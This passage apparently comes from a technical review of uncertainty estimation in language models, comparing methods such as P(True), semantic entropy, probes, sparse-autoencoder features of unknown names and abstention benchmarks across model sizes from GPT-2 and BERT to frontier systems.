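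Three datasets are too few to establish the link with α, and the newer families improved on prose somewhat faster than the older ones. Larger models still write better text, since their log loss is lower. Instruction tuning reduces entropy, which helps explain why assistants can write long, coherent answers. But it also raises log loss on human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

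### What GPT-2 and BERT can test

| Form of self-assessment | Change with capacity | GPT-2 | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of lettered answers | Better calibrated from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters | Unsuitable | Only as a fine-tuned classifier |
| P(True) | Better in Anthropic's series; mixed across newer families | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| P(IK) | Better ranking, including on some new tasks | Possible, with a severe floor effect | Only for another model's answers |
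| Stated confidence | Typical level almost unchanged up to 14 billion; ranking better in some families | Unsuitable | Impossible |
| Entropy calibration | Barely better on prose, better on code | Suitable | Unsuitable |

GPT-2 often chooses the option labeled (A) even when it is wrong. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) gave the four sizes of GPT-2 multiple-choice questions on which (A) was always wrong. On ARC, the models chose (A) between 55% and 98% of the time. P(True) assigns (A) to "True", so GPT-2 would tend to approve whatever it had written. This bias can also inflate scores. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right answer was always the first option, so a model that always chose (A) would have scored 100% before Shen shuffled the options.

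A constant preference for (A) wouldn't by itself spoil the AUROC, because it could raise every score without changing their order. A more serious problem is that a model's answer may change when the options are reordered. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) put each question's four options in all 24 possible orders and counted how often a model chose its most common answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored close to 25%, the score of a model that ignores the content and always chooses the same letter. GPT-3 did much worse than two versions of it that were trained further, one on code and the other on instructions, so training matters here as well as size. Kadavath's smallest model had fewer parameters than this GPT-2 but far more training text, about 10% of it code.

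Asking GPT-2 to state its confidence has a similar drawback. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a model without instruction training stated no confidence when it simply continued the prompt. GPT-2 has no instruction training either. Researchers could fine-tune it to add a number after each answer, but the result would depend heavily on that fine-tuning.

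P(IK) needs only sampled answers and an extra output, so GPT-2 could learn it, but on hard questions nearly all the labels would be "I don't know". BERT doesn't write answers, but it could learn from a record of which questions a larger model gets right. Since models A and B predicted each other's successes almost as well as their own, BERT might do this fairly well, but it would be estimating how hard a question is for the other model.

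Entropy calibration suits GPT-2 because it requires only text the model has written and the model's log loss on human text. If the exponent of −0.05 holds, GPT-2's error on prose should be a fair guide to that of a much larger model without post-training. On code, GPT-2's error would greatly overstate the larger model's.

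## Comparisons of detection methods across model sizes

A researcher who can test detection methods only on a small model needs the method that works best there to also work best on a large model. For flagging unfamiliar inputs, the best distance measure differed between RoBERTa and LLaMA, but using RoBERTa's best measure on LLaMA would have barely reduced detection performance. Methods for catching wrong answers differ much more, in both accuracy and compute, so choosing the wrong one does more harm.

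### How semantic entropy works

Variation among a model's sampled answers is a useful warning sign only if paraphrases count as one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which counts them this way.

The model first writes several answers to the question, usually ten. A second, smaller model then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, one adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and takes the entropy of the totals:

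semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three separate answers gives

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94

Merging the two that mean Paris gives

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94. Ordinary entropy is 0.94 in both cases, although the model puts much more probability on a single meaning in the first case.

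DeBERTa, a relative of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI's sentence pairs, sorts the answers. It agreed with human labels on about 93% of a sample from TriviaQA. Kuhn and colleagues give its size as 1.5 billion parameters, while *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) gives a few hundred million. Both figures are far below the 30 billion parameters of the model whose answers it sorted. A model this small can sort them because recognizing that two short answers mean the same thing is much easier than knowing which answer is right. Like the small embedding models in T3, an older type of model can therefore be a useful part of a detector for a larger one.

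Aichberger and colleagues also use DeBERTa to find words whose replacement would change an answer's meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, but replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not. The large model then continues the sentence from the new word. On CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, ten answers produced this way contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten ordinary samples.

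### Semantic entropy on larger OPT models

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, none of them post-trained. On the largest model, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Ordinary entropy adjusted for answer length scored 0.80 and 0.75. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers scored 0.79 on TriviaQA. The count averaged 3.9 for questions the model got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right.

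They also report that the advantage of semantic entropy increased with model size. If so, a test on the smallest model would have understated this advantage. Aichberger and colleagues reran the method on the same four model sizes, and their results suggest that much of the trend on TriviaQA came from how the original study calculated the entropy.

The original calculation averaged −ln p(c) over the groups, giving each group equal weight. For the Paris example, this gives

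−(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 = 1.20

instead of 0.33, because the unlikely answer "London" counts as much as "Paris". Aichberger and colleagues instead weighted each group by its estimated probability. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| OPT parameters | Ordinary entropy | Semantic entropy, original calculation | Semantic entropy, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 billion | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.804 |
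| 6.7 billion | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| 13 billion | 0.820 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
| 30 billion | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.831 |

With the original calculation, semantic entropy trails slightly on the two smaller models and leads slightly on the two larger ones. With the correction, it leads at every size by 0.017 to 0.019. On CoQA, however, the corrected method's lead over ordinary entropy grew from 0.051 to 0.069.

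The correction made a much bigger difference on TruthfulQA, raising the smallest model's score from 0.405 to 0.846. With the correction, going from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters added only 0.018. TruthfulQA results for these models are erratic (ordinary entropy scored 0.510, 0.712 and 0.542 on the three larger sizes), so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, an implementation error can evidently make a method do worse than others on a small model, and this is easy to mistake for an effect of model size.

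### P(True) overtakes sampling on long answers

Kuhn and colleagues found that P(True) did far worse than semantic entropy on OPT. The result was different on more recent models. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models that answer questions about images. They have 2 to 72 billion parameters and come from two generations each of the InternVL and Qwen-VL families.

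Kernel language entropy (KLE) was the best sampling method overall. It refines semantic entropy by allowing for partial agreement between answers. "Paris, in northern France" implies "Paris", but not vice versa, so semantic entropy counts them as two different meanings. KLE gives the pair half the weight of a full match, then computes an entropy from the whole network of matches. Another method, VL-Uncertainty, also blurs the image and rephrases the question before each new answer.

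Seifi and colleagues grouped the models by size, with four in each group. These are the average AUROCs on long answers:

| Method | 2 billion | 7–8 billion | 26–72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| KLE | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Anyone who chose a method by its results on the smallest models would have picked KLE, which performs worse than P(True) on the largest ones. KLE also needs much more compute because it runs the model 11 times per question, once for the answer and ten times for the samples, while P(True) runs it twice.

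The size of P(True)'s lead is less certain than it appears in the table. On the largest models, P(True) beats KLE by 0.04 and VL-Uncertainty by only 0.03, and the long-answer tests contain just 278 questions. Scores varied by no more than 0.01 between runs, but all runs used the same questions, so this range does not account for variation between questions. The evidence that P(True) improves with model size is stronger. Its average score across all the tests rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in InternVL2, 0.71 to 0.74 in InternVL3.5, 0.65 to 0.77 in Qwen2-VL and 0.66 to 0.75 in Qwen3-VL.

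On those averages, which include short answers, P(True) beat KLE for only one of the 12 models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. KLE would therefore still be a reasonable choice for most of these models, but the reversal matters for an assistant that mainly writes long answers.

Size alone can't explain why P(True) works on these models. The largest OPT model tested has 30 billion parameters, more than the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2, on which P(True) scored 0.74. The InternVL and Qwen-VL models are also much newer and, unlike OPT, were trained to follow instructions.

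### Does the method matter more than the model?

Seifi and colleagues conclude that the choice of method affects AUROC more than the choice of model. Average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods, but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models.

The two ranges are not quite comparable because each model's figure averages three strong methods (P(True), KLE and one form of token entropy), while the range across methods includes some very weak ones. Scores for the three strong methods alone ranged from 0.67 to 0.74, about as widely as the scores across models. Still, a good method can make up for a large difference in model size. KLE on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 0.71, the same as token entropy on the 72-billion-parameter version.

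The model mattered more when Seifi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions a system can answer while getting at most 20% of its answers wrong. Coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across models and from 0.17 to 0.46 across methods. The model had more effect largely because coverage depends on its accuracy as well as on the detector. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a perfect detector could let through those 60 answers plus 15 wrong ones, for a coverage of 0.75. If it gets only 40 right, the limit is 0.50. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, and a detector tested on a weak model will tend to look less useful than it would be on a strong one.

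On long answers, the best method, P(True), reached a coverage of only 0.36, though the models' average accuracy would have allowed 0.70.

### Answer length

The ranking also depends on how long the answers are. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all 12 models.

| Method | Model runs per question | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
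| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| KLE | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

These columns come from different tests, so something other than length could have caused the differences. Seifi and colleagues checked this by asking 218 questions twice, once for only the final answer and once for a detailed answer. Accuracy barely changed (55.4% and 54.6%), but the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

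The likely reason is that token entropy in a one-word answer reflects uncertainty about the answer itself. In a long answer, the model may split probability between "large" and "big" with no uncertainty about the facts, and the highest token entropy can come from that harmless choice. P(True) improves on full answers because they give the model more to evaluate than a single word does.

Semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all of a model's samples mean the same thing. On one multiple-choice test, ten samples contained only 1.4 distinct meanings on average, so many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero. When Seifi and colleagues asked the four largest models the same kind of question without answer options, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80.

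An engineer can also use more than one method. Seifi and colleagues used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for anything longer. This matched KLE's average AUROC of 0.74 with two runs instead of 11. They raised the average to 0.79 by adding a third run, in which the model could reply "unknown", and flagging every question where it did. The combination requires token probabilities, so users of many closed systems couldn't apply it.

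### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. The models in this study wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, so they almost always picked the most probable token. On short answers, token entropy scored 0.62 when measured during that run and 0.75 when measured in a separate run at a temperature of 1. This gain of 0.13 is larger than the average improvement in P(True) between the smallest and largest models.

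A low temperature hides a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40% at temperature 1. At 0.1, "cat" gets about 98%. The sampling settings also discard the least likely tokens once the others add up to 90%, so "dog" is removed and the entropy is exactly zero. With two candidates, this happens whenever the more likely one has more than about 55% at temperature 1, and a detector can't rank answers that all have a score of zero.

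Too much randomness in sampling can make semantic entropy less effective. On OPT, Kuhn and colleagues got the best results from semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, the models often produced nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and DeBERTa's accuracy at grouping them by meaning fell to 61%. Length-adjusted entropy then beat semantic entropy on CoQA, so changing the temperature reversed the ranking for the same models.

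Experiments on a classifier such as BERT couldn't have revealed these effects. Its answer is always a single label, so answer length can't vary. No two of its labels mean the same thing, so grouping them by meaning changes nothing. If BERT assigns a probability of 70% to "positive" and 30% to "negative", drawing ten samples only gives a rough estimate of probabilities that are already known exactly.

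Temperature also affects classifiers and generative models differently. In a classifier with two labels, changing the temperature leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as nothing is discarded. In a generative model, choosing a different token changes the probabilities of every token after it, so Seifi and colleagues needed a separate run to measure entropy at a higher temperature.

### The same question on text-only models

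*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods on text-only models. Its open models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, but they include two families at two sizes each, which is enough to test whether P(True) always improves with size. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA. EigV, another sampling method, estimates how many distinct meanings the samples contain, allowing for partial agreement.

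| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| EigV | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 0.836 |

In Qwen3, P(True) rose from joint twelfth of the 16 methods to first. This matches the direction Seifi and colleagues found, but it happened at only 4 billion parameters and on short answers, where P(True) had been fairly weak in the vision-language models. In Llama, P(True) stayed close to guessing at both sizes, and EigV led throughout. P(True) evidently does not overtake sampling at the same size in every model family.

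The results differ more between the two model families than between the two sizes within either family. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B are nearly the same size, yet the probability of the whole answer scores 0.09 higher than EigV on Qwen3 and 0.24 lower on Llama. Ou and colleagues attribute the difference in P(True) to Qwen3's greater ability to assess its own outputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probability of the whole answer requires no self-assessment and is also much less informative on Llama.

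On HumanEval's programming problems, the ranking changed in the other direction. P(True) scored highest on Qwen3-1.7B, at 0.703, but on Qwen3-4B it scored 0.636, below BSDetector's 0.757. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's own judgement. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the margin of error on each score is more than 0.04, so this reversal may be partly due to chance.

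Semantic entropy worked well even on Llama 3.2 1B, which has fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2. A small model can therefore be useful for testing sampling methods. But the ranking of methods on that model would have poorly predicted the ranking on Qwen3-4B, where the probability of the whole answer did better than semantic entropy with a fraction of the compute.

When Ou and colleagues averaged the results for seven measures across the four open models, EigV and the closely related Deg did best, even though EigV was clearly beaten on Qwen3-4B. For choosing a method for a new model, results from a few hundred labelled questions put to that model, at the answer length and temperature it will use, would be better evidence than an average over other models of any size.

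## Signs of unfamiliarity in a model's internal activity

Scores and rankings of methods varied from model to model, even between models of similar size. The reason a method works might vary less. If models of very different sizes represent a lack of facts about a name in a similar way, a researcher could study that representation in a small model and then look for it in a large one. The researcher would look in the vectors that a model computes for each token.

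### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one of these vectors and leaves the model itself unchanged. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If h = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the total is 1 and the probability is 73%. To build an uncertainty probe, a researcher records the model's vectors on a few hundred questions, marks which answers were right, and fits the weights to predict those marks. P(IK) is similar, but Kadavath's group trained the whole model along with the extra output.

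A probe uses whatever predicts its labels. If the science questions in its training set were hard and the film questions easy, a probe that only detected science would score well on that set but fail elsewhere.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 possible features, most of them zero for any given token. Its training penalizes both inaccurate reconstruction and heavy use of features. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it is active.

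Steering artificially strengthens a feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's vector. It tests whether the feature affects the output or only occurs alongside it.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model has facts about a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters) on nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

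They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. To find features that worked for all four kinds of name, they ranked each one by its lowest score. A feature scoring 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would rank below one scoring 0.5 on all four kinds. This gave one feature for known names, and reversing the subtraction gave one for unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, the first was active on "12 Angry Men" and the second on the invented title "20 Angry Men". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features, and in all three models the best ones were in the middle layers.

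These features might only track how predictable the words are. If so, GPT-2's perplexity could measure the same thing. Ferrando and colleagues rejected this explanation because the features' correlations with token probability were at most 0.067. But the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across all tokens. If one treats the feature as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens where it is active are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, which is a large difference. The unknown-name feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, so this objection is much weaker for that feature.

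Steering gave stronger evidence. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some questions about unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, before post-training, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. A model without post-training, such as GPT-2, is therefore a plausible place to look for the signal, though not for the refusals, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test any model that small.

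The steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the model's own, so the feature may have less effect in normal use than it did here.

A model can have an internal signal of unfamiliarity that its answers don't reflect. When prompted with "Are you sure you know" followed by an unknown name, Gemma 2 2B still favored "yes".

### The same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant of undisclosed size, declines questions about unknown names. They approximated the model with a network of readable features, then traced which features contributed to a particular word of the answer.

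The researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. For an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", features for unfamiliar names increase this activity, and the model outputs an apology. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress it, and the model outputs "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model output a seemingly random sport.

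This mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model refuse to answer. The model can evidently recognize a name without knowing the answer, so a detector based on these features would tend to miss errors about famous people.

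The table compares the four models. In Gemma and Llama, later layers retrieve facts by attending to the name. For the attention row, Ferrando and colleagues compared the unknown-name feature with ten random features and counted how often it reduced this attention significantly more.

| Part of the mechanism | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
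| Separate features for known and unknown names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strengthening the unknown-name feature causes refusals | Almost always | Less strongly | Less strongly | Not for Michael Jordan |
| Strengthening the known-name feature reduces refusals | Slightly | Less than in 2B | No | Yes, for Michael Batkin |
| Unknown-name feature reduces attention to the name | 9 of 10 comparisons | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |
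| Refusal is the default until a known name suppresses it | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |

Only the first row shows the same result in all four models. In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-name feature did reduce attention in 9 of 10 comparisons, so the larger model may have the same mechanism in a lower-ranked feature. The evidence for the default refusal comes from a few prompts in one model. Anthropic's researchers also needed strong interventions, and they think they identified only part of the mechanism.

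### From familiar to unfamiliar text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, studied a broader kind of novelty than names by making ordinary text gradually less familiar. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no spelling mistakes. They then put typos in a growing share of the words. With a typo in every word, the text activated nearly 30% more features than clean text did.

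Their "energy score" combines two signs of unfamiliarity:

energy = (reconstruction error / s) + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training text, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature is active in training. A feature that is active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one that is active half the time has a weight of zero. Text therefore scores high if the autoencoder reconstructs its vectors badly or needs rare features to do so. These are the AUROCs for telling misspelled stories from clean ones with the small GPT-2:

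| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Suresh and colleagues repeated parts of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 80% of words raised its average energy score from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores of clean and misspelled text overlapped more than in GPT-2. They attribute the greater overlap to the many typos that were probably in Llama's training data.

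The Llama result is also harder to interpret. The small GPT-2 processes one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change the number of tokens. Llama's tokens are pieces of words, and a misspelled word often splits into more of them, which could activate more features even if the text were familiar. GPT-2's autoencoder was trained on the same stories as GPT-2 itself, but Llama's was trained on chatbot conversations, a tiny sample of the kinds of text in Llama's own training data. A high score in Llama may only mean that a text is unlike those conversations.

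Typos also lowered accuracy, including in models whose internal activity outsiders can't see. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The typos may have lowered accuracy partly by disrupting recall of memorized questions. On a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions from the training data, typos in 75% of words lowered Llama's accuracy by only 7.4 points, less than half the drop from typos in 5% of words on the original.

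Suresh and colleagues expect the internal pattern to hold in frontier models because it appeared at both 25 million and 8 billion parameters. That is reasonable as a hypothesis, but two models with different tokens and different autoencoders can't show how the strength of the signal changes with size. The signal was also much weaker on a less artificial task. A classifier that used the number of extra active features to tell successful jailbreaks of Llama from failed ones was right only 67.8% of the time. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.)

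### Whether probes work on new tasks

Probes trained to predict whether a model's answer is right often fail on questions from a different source than their training questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead trains probes to predict whether the model's semantic entropy is high, meaning that its sampled answers vary widely in meaning. The training labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to mark the answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model per question, and the model doesn't have to generate an answer if the probe reads its internal vector at the end of the question.

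On familiar question sets, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. On question sets left out of training, semantic entropy probes were better at finding wrong answers in every model:

| Model | Answer length | Gain in AUROC over probes trained on right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | Short | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | Short | 0.105 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 0.077 |
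| Llama 2 70B | Short | 0.079 |
| Llama 2 70B | One sentence | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 70B | One sentence | 0.062 |

A test on Phi-3 Mini would have correctly predicted which kind of probe works better on a model 18 times as large. For short answers, the better probe's advantage on Llama 2 was nearly the same at 7 and 70 billion parameters. That advantage shrank by almost three quarters when the larger version was asked for full sentences, so answer length affected it far more than model size did. The probes still did worse than measuring semantic entropy directly from ten samples.

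Kossen and colleagues also checked whether the probe responds to the model's uncertainty or just to the question. When they added a passage that contained the answer, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on trivia rose from 26% to 78% and the probe's estimate of uncertainty fell, although the probe had not been trained with such passages. On a set of biomedical questions, however, the probe could probably do well just by detecting yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers.

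Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared probes on 19 types of internal signal, using models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven question sets. When the training and test questions came from the same set, simple linear probes on the raw vectors were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. The linear probes' advantage shrank on a new question set, especially when the format also changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Performance dropped less with signals that compress the model's activity, such as its ten highest token probabilities. *U-Space* (2026) tested five other supervised methods and also found that strong results on one benchmark often failed to transfer to another.

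Srey's hardest test applied probes trained on these question sets to individual claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. Probes that used compressed signals were among the best methods on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, methods that needed no training were often as good or better, and some probes did about as well as guessing on some subjects.

Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation generally made it harder for a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though accuracy didn't fall. Longer reasoning partly restored the separation. A probe developed on direct answers may therefore need retraining for a system that always reasons before answering.

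### Moving a probe from one model to another

Kossen's group trained a new probe for each model. Their results show that the same method works on models of different sizes, but they don't show that weights learned on one model work on another. Usually the weights can't even be applied directly to another model, because the vectors differ in length. The small GPT-2 has 768 numbers per vector and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. The order of the numbers is also arbitrary in both models.

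*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by describing each vector through its similarity to a shared set of anchor examples. On trivia, probes moved between models this way came within 0.015 AUROC of probes trained on the target model, after some calibration. On partly written solutions to mathematics problems, they scored 0.780, 0.038 lower than same-model probes. On TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama 3.2 3B from another model was near chance, even though the information was present in Llama's internal activity and a probe trained on Llama itself worked well.

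Models closer to BERT's size show a similar problem. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on code or language data. Retraining their weights on the same features fixed this, so the larger model had usable features but the probes needed different weights.

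A probe that only measures question difficulty would appear to transfer well to a new model without detecting what that model has learned, because the same questions tend to be hard for many models. Kadavath's two 12-billion-parameter models, for example, predicted each other's successes almost as well as their own.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, control for difficulty by using questions that a model gets right at one stage of its training and wrong at another. On all the Jeopardy questions, a confidence score based on the probability of Marin 8B's top answer had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.890 for an estimator trained on the versions of the model being tested. On questions where one version was right and another wrong, the AUROCs fell to 0.760 and 0.825 respectively. Neither method is a linear probe, but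 the same kind of test would show how much of a transferred probe's score comes from difficulty.

For closed systems, Srey and colleagues tried passing the generated claims through an open model and applying that model's probe. This could be useful, but it measures the open model's internal response to the claim, so it may flag a true claim that only the larger system has learned.

### Using a shared mechanism in a larger model

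Finding unknown-name features in four models is a good reason to look for them in a fifth. The earlier work also suggests which layers to search (the middle ones) and which experiment to run, but it doesn't provide an alarm threshold for the new model. In the small GPT-2, the average energy score was 527.9 for children's stories and 600.4 for Shakespeare. In Llama, clean stories averaged 771.8, so any threshold between the two GPT-2 averages would flag the average clean story as unfamiliar.

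An engineer can correct for scale by measuring how many standard deviations a text scores above the model's average for familiar text. In the small GPT-2, a threshold of two standard deviations caught 99.8% of heavily misspelled samples and flagged 2.3% of clean ones. But the best threshold depended on the type and severity of the change, so an engineer would still need to test it on the larger model with examples of the kinds of novelty that matter there.

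Error rates also varied between models with the same kinds of feature. Ferrando and colleagues tested theirs on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

As expected, the unknown-name feature was active on new songs more often than the known-name feature in every model. But a detector based on the unknown-name feature would have missed 47% of the songs with Gemma 2 2B and 24% with Llama. The known-name feature was active on new songs almost four times as often in the larger Gemma as in the smaller one, though some of the titles may also belong to older songs.

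Steering results can't fill this gap, because a direction that strongly changes a model's behaviour may still be a poor detector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) found that the best direction for detecting whether a model would fail to answer correctly differed from the best one for steering it. Depending on the model, 68% to 92% of those failures were abstentions rather than wrong answers, so the detection direction mainly separated questions the model would decline from those it would answer correctly. If a developer changed when the model declines, that direction could become a worse detector even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

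## Tests of released frontier models

BERT can't decline to answer a question, and OpenAI never trained GPT-2 to do so. Experiments on these models therefore don't test whether a model admits that it can't answer, which users of modern assistants see every day. Tests of released frontier models measure this directly, but outside researchers get a finished product and can rarely change one thing about it at a time.

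### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and on answerable ones for comparison. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. For several mathematics and science datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, so a model might have to calculate a total without the amounts.

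One group of questions tests a kind of novelty. The answers to these questions changed between the October and December 2024 versions of a current-affairs dataset. A model trained before the change was not trained on the new answers, but its response can include a warning that its information may be out of date. On these questions, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less.

A model counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know", asks for a missing detail, points out a false premise or adds a caveat about its uncertainty. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 0.71. Models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

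Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Its precision and recall on that sample imply that it missed 17% of real abstentions and mistook about 9% of firm answers for abstentions. If those rates held for every model, a true gap of 0.10 between two models' abstention rates would be measured as about 0.07, so the judge's errors would shrink differences between models but not create them. However, the sample included no reasoning models, and the judge's error rates may differ on their style of answer. The judge's prompt also indicated whether abstention was the right response, which could have biased its labels.

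### Size and the stages of post-training

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on abstention. Their evidence is Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct series, where recall was 0.66 at 8 billion parameters, 0.64 at 70 billion and 0.68 at 405 billion.

Their results for other versions of Llama 3.1 complicate this. Tülu 3 is a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's base models, releasing a copy after each stage of post-training. The first stage trains the model on example answers. The next makes responses that people prefer more likely, and the last is reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. These are the average recalls:

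| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, no post-training | 0.44 | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Meta's Instruct version | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Tülu 3 after example answers | 0.43 | 0.57 | Not tested |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 0.53 | 0.67 | Not tested |
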